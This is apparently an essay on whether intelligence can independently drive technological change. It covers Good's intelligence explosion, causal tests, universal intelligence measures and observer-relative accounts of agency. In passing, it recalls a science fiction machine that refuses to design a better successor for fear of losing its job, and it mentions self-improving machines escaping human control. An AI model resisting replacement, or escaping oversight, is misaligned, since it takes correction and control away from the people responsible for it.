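# Can intelligence drive technological change on its own? Agency-centred and embodied views of intelligence

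## What it means to call intelligence an independent driver

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of systems builds a more intelligent one. The standard argument for expecting one comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

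Good thought that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but people still use the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the claim that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In such forecasts, intelligence can speed up invention by itself. Some critics doubt that intelligence is the kind of thing that can do this. They hold that it is an activity of bodies in a world, or only a description that observers give of systems that act.

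### What Good assumed about causes

Good inferred the quality of the next machine directly from the designer's ability, but someone must first make the parts, pay for them, put them together and test whether the design works.

Good guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He expected designers to find the right settings by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. He wanted the machine's network to have adequate links to senses and motor organs, and he thought the machine would be easier to teach if it were "somewhat of a robot". He also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. But he left these practical needs out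 of his argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a better designer is enough to produce a better machine and the explosion follows "unquestionably".

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, objects to this step. He argues that new machines are the product of a large system of advanced tools, in which human ingenuity is one component with many roles. Computer programs already make calculations that no person could make, and designers in virtually every technical field depend on them. Superhuman abilities have therefore been helping to build superhuman abilities for some time, and the result has been continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a related distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological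 artefacts.

A defender of Good can fairly answer that existing programs surpass people only at particular tasks, whereas his machine would surpass them at every task. This makes past growth weaker evidence than Vinding suggests. But it does not supply the missing premise about how tools, materials and trials affect the pace of technological change when only the designer improves.

### The basic terms

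Technological change is the arrival and spread of new or better tools, materials and methods, and its rate is how much of this happens in a given time. Intelligence is, provisionally, the ability to work out how to reach goals, including in unfamiliar circumstances. Good mentions a similar definition, the ability to adapt to new circumstances. Even a provisional definition is open to dispute. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's reasoning as numbered premises and notes that they presuppose a single thing called intelligence that can be compared between systems.

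Computation is the process in which a physical device follows a procedure to turn inputs into outputs. More computation does not by definition mean more intelligence, and Chalmers likewise does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Philosophers disagree about what else agency requires. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes three camps. The first requires intentions based on beliefs and desires, the second does not require prior intentional planning, and the third grades agents by their ability to reflect. For example, a dog eats when hungry, while a person can also ask why she eats under stress. The broad definition from Abel and colleagues does not settle this disagreement. Embodiment means having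 a body through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them.

### Testing for a cause

When the air pressure drops, a barometer falls and a storm often follows. The reading predicts the storm, but turning the needle by hand won't cause one. The interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, starts from cases like this. On this account, we find out whether X causes Y by changing X from outside, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether Y changes.

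The change has to be surgical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives Woodward's four requirements for it. The intervention alone must set the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. (A drug trial breaks this rule if handing out pills makes patients feel better whatever the pills contain.) It must not be caused by something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path through X. A natural event with the right causal history can count as an intervention, even if no human is involved.

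Applied to the present question, with T for the rate of technological change, I for the intelligence at work and B for everything else (equipment, materials, energy, money, accumulated knowledge), the effect of raising intelligence from i₁ to i₂ is

T(set I = i₂, given B) − T(set I = i₁, given B).

When causes interact rather than simply add up, the same increase in intelligence (I) can produce a great deal of technological change against one background (B) and none against another. The claim that intelligence causes technological change is therefore incomplete without a stated background and range.

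Passing this test also shows only a little about a factor. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, and adding either one where the other is present starts the fire, so both are causes and equally necessary. Yet people blame the match. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, explains why using the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a factor would have produced the outcome in a situation where both were absent. For the match, this is the probability that there is oxygen in the room, which is close to one. For oxygen, it is the probability that someone is striking a match, which is close to zero. If 99 rooms in 100 contain oxygen and, independently, someone strikes a match in one room in 100, the match scores 0.99 and the oxygen 0.01.

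Pearl remarks that for a chemist the roles of the match and oxygen are reversed, because fire is oxidation, oxygen is the active agent, and the match merely supplies local heat. The gap between them comes from how common oxygen and lit matches are, not from the chemistry. In a sealed chamber with constant sparks and no air, letting in oxygen would be the sufficient cause.

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) gives the example of a house fire that investigators trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit could not have burned the house down alone. It also needed inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. It was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together sufficed for the fire, though other sets would have sufficed too. Mackie also argues that causal questions are asked relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which one looks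 for what makes the difference. "What causes influenza?" has one answer for human beings in general and another for people in places where the virus is already present.

In Good's argument, workshops, materials and power belong to the causal field, like the oxygen in a fire, and a capable enough designer is the match. That may be right for a rich industrial society with few first-rate engineers, but in a society with many able people and hardly any instruments, the instruments would be the match. So even if intelligence is sufficient to cause technological change in particular circumstances, we can infer very little from this about a runaway process, which would push intelligence far outside the circumstances in which anyone has observed its effects.

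### Three conditions for an independent driver

In what follows, an independent driver of technological change is a factor that meets three conditions.

- *Effect*: raising the factor alone raises the rate of technological change.
- *No early cap*: the rate goes on rising as the factor does, and other inputs do not soon bring the gains to a halt.
- *Own growth*: the factor does not owe its own growth mainly to those other inputs.

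Each of these calls for a different thought experiment. To test for effect, we would raise intelligence by one step, hold everything else fixed and watch the rate of invention. To test for a cap, we would keep raising intelligence and watch whether the rate keeps up. To test for own growth, we would hold the other inputs fixed, leave intelligence alone and see whether it continues to grow. An intervention that sets the level of intelligence cuts it off from its usual causes, so the ordinary interventionist test can show what intelligence does but not whether it would keep growing or where more of it would come from.

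The words "soon" and "mainly" deliberately make the definition a matter of degree. Every process on Earth needs energy and materials, so requiring complete self-sufficiency would rule out intelligence as an independent driver before anyone had looked at the evidence.

The own-growth condition needs care when there is feedback. More capable machines might design better chips, which in turn make machines more capable. We can test whether intelligence is growing by itself in this case by imagining that the supply of chips is frozen. If the machines keep improving by writing better programs, the condition holds. If they stall, intelligence and chip manufacture drive progress together, and a forecast has to model both. The machine in Good's answer to the science fiction story seems to be the second kind, because it improves by acquiring new equipment. Progress could still be very fast when the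 condition fails, but predicting its pace requires knowing how quickly the equipment can arrive.

### Two laboratories

Two hypothetical laboratories develop new alloys. They have the same building, budget, library and suppliers, and each has one test rig that can run 100 trials a year. They differ only in the ability of their staff. In the ordinary laboratory, the staff need 50 trials to find a usable alloy, so they produce two a year. In the other, abler staff choose their trials better and need only 20, so they produce five. The difference in ability therefore explains the difference in output, and the effect condition clearly holds.

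If customers will not use an alloy until it has passed ten trials for strength, fatigue and corrosion, however sure its inventors are of the result, then greater ability in the second laboratory can raise output only so far. Even staff who never guessed wrong would need ten trials per alloy, so the laboratory could produce at most ten alloys a year. The abler staff already produce half that many. Once the laboratory reached the limit, a second rig would raise output when greater ability could not. How close actual research is to such limits is an empirical question. The figures here show only that ability can have a large effect on output even when the limit is low.

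The own-growth condition can fail in the same pair of laboratories. The abler staff may have become abler by spending ten years at universities with good instruments and learning from the published results of thousands of earlier trials, which they could afford to do because earlier inventions had made their society rich. If those inputs stopped growing, the supply of still abler recruits might stop growing too. The comparison doesn't show this, because it takes the difference in ability as given. Someone who saw only the two output figures could easily conclude that ability drives progress in alloys, but that would be true only in the weak sense.

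The outcome of the example would be different if the staff could test alloys reliably by calculation, or could train their own successors to a higher level without new data or equipment. Believers in an intelligence explosion rely on these possibilities.

### Three views of what intelligence is

The discussion so far has treated intelligence as a quantity that could in principle be increased. Whether it is such a quantity depends on what intelligence is, and there are three views to consider.

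On the capacity view, intelligence is an agent's real ability to reach goals in many environments. This fits how AI researchers usually talk. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) reports broad agreement that an agent is something that can decide and act on its own and thereby change its surroundings in ways that serve its goals.

On the attribution view, systems act, and "intelligence" is something observers ascribe to them. Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about agency. They argue that whether even a thermostat counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, which is an observer's prior choices about where the system ends and what counts as a goal or as adaptation. They leave open how intelligence relates to agency, so the attribution view goes beyond their argument.

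The embodied view is that intelligence is, or depends on, a body's continuing interaction with its surroundings. *A Matter of Time* (2026) presents a theory of biological agency close to this view. It describes an agent as a physical system whose parts decay and need rebuilding, and which adjusts how it interacts with its environment based on what it anticipates.

People use the label "agency-centred" for both the capacity view and the attribution view. This causes confusion, since "intelligence belongs to agents" can mean that agents possess it or that observers credit them with it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to inferring agency from outward behaviour alone, because systems that work in entirely different ways then receive the same name. This objection is a problem for the capacity view, which takes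 the name to mark a real capacity inside the system, but much less so for the attribution view, which already treats the name as something observers assign.

The interventionist test gives different results on each view. If intelligence is a capacity, one can at least describe an experiment that raises it and holds everything else fixed. If it is an attribution, an observer could raise it by choosing another reference frame, without changing the machine or the rate of invention, so the search for a cause has to move to whatever in the system produces its behaviour. If it is embodied interaction, it may be impossible to raise intelligence without changing the body or its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses a comparable case in physics. In general relativity, one cannot specify the distribution of matter and energy without referring to the geometry of spacetime, so arguably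 nobody could intervene on the distribution alone to see how the geometry changes, and it is doubtful whether "cause" is the right word for the relation between them. To deny that intelligence could be an independent driver at all, a defender of the embodied view would have to show that intelligence is about as hard to separate from its surroundings as matter and energy are from the geometry of spacetime.

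## Intelligence as an agent's capacity to reach goals

A forecast that more intelligence will bring faster invention requires a way to tell when one system is more intelligent than another. On the capacity view, this depends on what agents can do, and several researchers have tried to measure it numerically. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

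### Universal intelligence

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins each round and the player keeps them if she correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head. If they are biased, a capable player will notice after a while and change her guess.

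The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
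- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine" (an idealised computer that can run any program).
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments in E are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. By this principle, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's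 razor as a basis for the measure.

The measure ranks simple agents much as one would expect. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do nothing outside chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, since no program can find K for every environment, but Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments.

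### The choice of reference machine

Suppose only two environments matter, a maze with a complexity of 2 bits and a weight of 0.25, and a market with a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 0.03125. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, while agent B's is 0.5 in the maze and 1.0 in the market. On another reference machine, the two complexities might be swapped.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
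|---|---|---|
| Maze 2 bits, market 5 bits | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.231 | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.156 |
| Maze 5 bits, market 2 bits | 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.078 | 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.266 |

A scores higher than B on the first machine and lower on the second, though neither agent has changed. This can happen because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A market, for example, takes only a few symbols to describe in a language with trading built in. Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translator, so an environment's complexity can differ between two machines by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is harmless for many purposes, but Υ uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of three bits changes an environment's weight eightfold.

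Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the choice was limited to simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be severe. They study AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible Υ if one uses the same reference machine to build and score it.

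Leike and Hutter's proof uses an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from a fixed routine. One can construct a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and so gets a very large weight. An AIXI agent built on that machine keeps to the routine because departing from it has a lower expected reward, so it never gets evidence that the penalty doesn't exist. When scored on an ordinary machine, its intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, on some machines an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

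They also say that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Requiring a short translator to some accepted machine doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose the accepted machine.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, so this comparison cannot replace weighting the environments. If two agents ever act differently, one can build an environment that leads them to the point where their actions first differ and rewards only one of them from then on.

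These proofs matter less for forecasting technology than for defining a universal measure, because they rely on environments built to make a particular agent do badly, and alloy designers don't work in such environments. A forecaster can restrict the comparison to problems that come up in research. In the two alloy laboratories, the abler staff needed fewer trials regardless of the reference machine. The forecaster still has to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each, which is similar to choosing the reference frame that Abel and colleagues describe for agency. The resulting number measures research ability rather than general intelligence.

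### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks that performance is the wrong thing to measure. Anyone with enough data can train a system to a high level at almost any task, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls this "buying" skill. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. In outline, each task contributes

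value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Priors are the share of the information in a solution that the system already had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives in training. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training needs a lot of changes before it can cope with the test.

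Chollet illustrates this difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both points is that positive numbers are "true". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of equal value, with a generalization difficulty of 0.6 for both. If the first has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.4, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. If the second has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second system is therefore twice as intelligent on this task, even though both perform equally well.

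This explains why people judge skill at chess differently in humans and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, probably with a general ability that they could have used to learn other things. A program that plays chess doesn't need that ability, and Chollet attributes the intelligence to the researchers who wrote the program.

Legg and Hutter had considered efficiency and left it out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This argument concerns computing resources, whereas Chollet is mainly concerned with information. Legg and Hutter also note that their measure takes account of how quickly an agent learns from data. Their main disagreement with Chollet is over a gigantic table of precomputed answers.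 Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be intelligent if it worked in enough environments, while on Chollet's definition it would score very low because its answers were all built in from the start.

Chollet's measure shares the problem of the reference machine, since he too assumes a fixed one, and he openly treats the value of each task as subjective. He offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. To apply it, he built ARC, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

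The two definitions come apart over what a forecaster should watch. Suppose that a company buys skill in many fields of engineering at once, by training a system on vast records of past work. Legg and Hutter would rate the system highly. Chollet might not, since the data did much of the work. The inventions would arrive at the same pace either way, so high intelligence in Chollet's sense is not necessary for faster invention. It may not be enough either. Chollet compares intelligence to a rate of conversion, from information about some situations to the ability to handle others, and a better rate does little for a system that receives no information to convert. (He had already argued against an intelligence explosion in an essay of 2017.)

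### Capacities as dispositions

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker says they had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. A process happens at a particular time, but an agent can have a capacity without using it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, and their usual example is fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did.

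Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence fits the same pattern. Calling a student good at mathematics means not only that she has solved some problems but also that she could solve others she has not yet seen. They also argue that intelligence is not any particular mechanism, since people with rather different brains can be equally intelligent. They accept the word "capacity" if it allows for degrees, down to dismal performance.

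Dispositions can also stay hidden. A fragile glass packed in soft material does not break when struck, but it is still fragile. Similarly, an engineer with no workshop may invent nothing and still have the ability to invent. So an agent that invents little may still be intelligent.

Barack and Jaegle go further and argue that intelligence is a disposition of agents in contexts, not of agents alone. They describe a battery, a wire and a socket that together light any bulb screwed into the socket. No part can do this without the others, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole. They argue that an agent similarly depends on its context, because its performance drops sharply outside the contexts to which it is adapted. In their view, one therefore cannot rank all agents on a single scale.

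This seems right about the whole task, but it dismisses the agent's own capacity too quickly. Barack and Jaegle grant that the battery has a disposition of its own, to drive a current through any wire attached to it. A stronger battery makes the light brighter even if the wire and socket stay the same. An agent could have a capacity in this narrower sense, which is all that the effect condition for an independent driver requires. But how much brighter the light becomes also depends on the wire and the bulb, so nobody could predict it from the battery alone.

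### The dormitive-virtue objection

In a 1673 comedy, Molière mocks a candidate for a medical degree who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. "She invented it because she was intelligent" can look just as circular. If intelligence is the ability to do things like inventing, and the invention is our only evidence that she had it, the explanation amounts to little more than that she invented it because she could.

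Universal intelligence is open to this charge because Υ is a weighted sum of an agent's successes, so a high Υ cannot explain those successes. Legg and Hutter themselves say that an agent with a high Υ works well in many environments "by definition".

The reply is that a measured capacity predicts success on tasks that played no part in the measurement. In 1905 the psychologist Alfred Binet put together 30 short tasks for children, such as comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. Legg and Hutter recount that the results predicted how well children did at school. They add that modern intelligence scores are stable in individuals over time and have considerable predictive power for mentally demanding pursuits. Success at counting coins might not have predicted success at anything else. Machines can be tested in the same way, by estimating Υ on one sample of environments and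 checking the estimate on another.

This answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a cause. A barometer reading also predicts weather that played no part in producing it, but doesn't cause that weather. Test scores might predict school results partly because well-taught children do better at both. Only an intervention that raised intelligence without changing the teaching could settle how much of the link is causal.

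Another limit matters more for an intelligence explosion. Opium does cause sleep, so the candidate's answer was true as far as it went, but he could not have used it to predict what ten times the dose would do. He would have needed to know how opium acts on the nervous system, including that enough of it stops the breathing. Similarly, a measured capacity can support predictions near the range where people have tested it. To forecast what machines will do far beyond that range, we need to know what in the machine produces its successes, and whether more of the same would go on producing them. If Barack and Jaegle are right that many different mechanisms can underlie the same intelligence, the effect of adding more may differ from one kind of machine to the next.

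### Intelligence as a resource

The arguments so far have assumed that there is an agent to measure. The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions this in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. He observes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with severe amnesia may have great expertise but be unable to learn anything new. In humans, learning and doing normally go together, but AI developers typically separate them, training a model first and then deploying it.

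Drexler also denies that intelligence has to be a person-like entity. He points to systems that solve mathematical problems or design proteins, and to models that delegate tasks to other models. Developers can run millions of copies of a model and update it with data from everywhere. In his view, all this amounts to intelligence, but it is only a pool of resources. He therefore sees so-called self-improvement as just AI research and development, a set of tasks increasingly done by AI systems.

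Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, lend this some support. They find no settled definition of "agent" and few ways to measure the properties its definitions mention. They also suggest that intelligence could arise from interactions across a distributed system.

A defender of the capacity view can accept most of this. Drexler himself calls intelligence "a capacity", so he is objecting to treating it as an entity. The definition of an independent driver does not require an entity either. Progress could accelerate if a pool of models did more and more of the work of making better models, even if no machine improved its "self". His argument bears more directly on whether advanced AI would have a will of its own. He grants in a footnote that powerful AI agents are possible, but thinks their value is surprisingly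 small because other arrangements are equally capable.

The pool does cause difficulty for the own-growth condition, which is that intelligence would keep growing if the other inputs stood still. With a single machine, it is fairly clear what counts as another input, but a pool that takes in data from everywhere has no obvious boundary. If the pool includes only the models, its growth depends on outside inputs, namely the data and the people who filter it. If the pool also includes the data and those people, it does drive its own growth, but "intelligence" then means most of the AI industry.

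### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that AI systems are agents but denies that they are intelligent. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied this thesis to large language models such as ChatGPT, and he has defended it since. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. A conversation with him in Public Seminar (2025) covered why solving a puzzle differs from understanding it.

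Floridi also rejects the idea of a coming "singularity", the point at which self-improving machines escape human control and understanding. If, as his thesis holds, AI has become more successful without becoming intelligent at all, its progress so far is not the start of an intelligence explosion and gives no reason to expect one.

Whether this works depends on what "intelligence" has to mean in the argument for an explosion. Good needed a machine that could design better machines. If a system could do that without understanding anything, each generation could still build a more capable one, and one could restate his argument with "ability to design machines" in place of "intelligence". Legg and Hutter similarly regard understanding as irrelevant to their purpose if it makes no difference to performance, and if it does make a difference, Υ already reflects it. On their definition, successful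 agency across a wide range of environments is intelligence.

Part of the dispute is therefore about words, and the meaning of "agent" also varies. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, notes that AI researchers often use the term without assuming that an agent has subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* recommends defining AI in a way that leaves open whether AI systems are agents.

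Floridi's thesis has more force as a prediction. A system that handles text statistically, without understanding it, might fail on problems unlike those in its training, and original research is full of such problems. Floridi once asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it gave a foolish reply although the question contains the answer. But Gahrn-Andersen (2025) reports in *Beyond symbol processing* that Floridi also observed that language models later learn to avoid most of these errors, so such failures may be temporary. The lack of understanding would count against an explosion only if it caused failures in research that further training did not remove.

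## Intelligence as an attribution made by observers

On the attribution view, the word "intelligent" partly reflects what observers know and care about. This view questions whether there is a fact about the system to disagree over, which both Floridi and his opponents assume when he says that AI systems are not intelligent and they say that they are. If the attribution view is right, a forecast that intelligence will speed up invention may be treating a description as a cause.

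### Turing, Maturana and Brooks

An early version of the view appears in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report Alan Turing wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether we apply it depends partly on our own reactions. In a passage that *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* discusses, he says our judgement depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the object's properties. We are rarely tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict, so one person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. The report also contains the first version of Turing's imitation game, in which a chess player must tell whether the opponent is a person or a program.

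Suppose a novice and a programmer both watch a chess program win 70 games out of 100. The novice sees a cunning opponent, while the programmer sees a search through possible moves. Once the programmer explains the search, the program may stop seeming intelligent to the novice, but it will still win about 70 games in 100. Turing's remark therefore explains the impression of intelligence better than it explains the wins. He also gave the object's properties as much weight as the observer's state of mind, so he was not claiming that intelligence exists only in the observer's mind.

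The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana built a theory of knowledge around the observer. *Biology of Cognition* (Maturana, 1970) starts from the principle that "anything said is said by an observer". An observer sees an organism and its surroundings at the same time and can interact with each separately. Maturana therefore distinguishes the organism's niche, everything it can interact with, from its environment, what the observer can interact with and treats as the organism's context. The two overlap only as far as the organism and the observer have a similar organisation. Two events that look different to the observer may be the same event for the organism. This suggests that when a biologist says an animal has solved a problem, the problem may exist only in the biologist's description.

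Maturana still treated cognition as real. He defined it as acting in ways relevant to a living system's own maintenance, and he held that every organism does this, with or without a nervous system. In this sense, a cell that absorbs a molecule and starts to process it is already engaged in cognition, although it describes nothing. He added that a living system changes continuously and, strictly speaking, stays the same unit only for an observer.

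The roboticist Rodney Brooks put the view more bluntly in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), writing that "intelligence is in the eye of the observer". He argued that no single component is the seat of intelligence. He cited Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who remarked that anyone who looks inside a program finds loops and trivial operations but never its "heart". Brooks likewise often found it hard to say which part of a robot had produced an action. He concluded that intelligence comes from the interactions of many components, and that one can determine it only from the system's total behaviour and how that behaviour appears in relation to the environment.

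If intelligence comes from many components interacting with their surroundings, it has no single location, but it need not depend on who is observing it. Similarly, no single part of a car engine delivers 100 kilowatts, but the whole engine does, and different engineers who test it will get about the same reading.

### The intentional stance

Brooks also reports other roboticists' conclusion that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals even if the robot does not manipulate symbols that stand for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worked out a general account of such talk, which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it will work as it is meant to. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a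 rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs.

In *The intentional stance*, Dennett considers the worry that this makes minds a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict activity on Wall Street from the movements of subatomic particles, without needing to think of a broker as wanting or believing anything. If people are not believers from the Martians' point of view, then whether someone is a believer seems to depend on who is observing them.

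Dennett answers that the Martians would miss patterns that are really there. A broker can place the same order by telephone or by typing it. The particles move differently in the two cases, and someone who tracked only particles would not see what the cases have in common. The Martians would also have to take the intentional stance towards themselves. Observers can choose a strategy, but their choice doesn't determine whether it works. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, which is also a strategy for predicting what people will do but works only by luck or vagueness.

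Dennett's position is therefore a mild form of realism. He accepts that there are facts about how well different attributions of beliefs and desires predict what a system does, but denies that there are further facts about which ones it "actually" has. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reads the intentional stance more starkly, as denying any observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. That reading leaves out the facts about predictive success, which are what matter to a forecaster.

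If success were the only requirement, the stance would apply very widely. Dennett allows that we can take it even towards a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that closing a switch will help. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all these cases and nothing else. Referring to the animal's goal groups the cases together and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A simple thermostat would fail this condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does. Bennett's condition leaves a role for the observer's interests, but whether a single mechanism covers all the cases is a fact about the system.

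### Four choices behind a judgment of agency

Abel and colleagues examine four conditions for agency, taken largely from earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets each one, and they conclude from this that agency depends on a reference frame.

- *It has a boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. The choice affects which policy counts as the best one for the agent.
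- *It is the source of its actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not start its own fall. One can test for this with a diagram of causes and effects, but which parts of the diagram come out as agents depends on the variables that the researcher put into it.
- *It has a goal.* One can describe anything as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that gives every outcome a reward of zero fits any behaviour at all, because nothing the system does can count as a mistake. The observer therefore needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful.
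- *It adapts.* A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, but it follows the same rule every day. The observer has to decide whether a change of output is enough or whether the rule itself must change.

Suppose two observers agree about a thermostat's boundary, the source of its actions and its goal. If one accepts any change of output as adaptation and the other requires a change of rule, only the first will call the thermostat an agent. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about every switch it has ever made.

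Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical, and they do not define reference frames mathematically or prove that agency depends on them. They argue only that plausible observers can reach opposite verdicts in many or nearly all cases, yet they conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame. Even if every measurement needs some choice, all the sensible choices may lead to the same verdict for some systems. They call the choices arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible and suggest predictive power as a candidate. If such a principle is right, the choices are not arbitrary.

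Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, explains in physical terms why the boundary an observer draws around an agent matters. In goal-directed behaviour, many different starting points lead to the same end. A footballer, for example, tries to get the ball into the net from wherever it is, and someone who sees only the end state cannot tell where the ball started. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting point cannot vanish and must have gone outside the boundary of whatever the observer calls the agent.

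Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, so all the gas ends up on the left. With three molecules that may each start on either side, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible starting arrangements but only one final one. An observer who looks only at the gas could say that it "wants" to be on the left. But the demon's memory, which started blank, now holds a record of the starting arrangement. An observer who counts the gas and the demon as one system finds eight possible states at the start and eight at the end, and sees nothing that looks like a goal.

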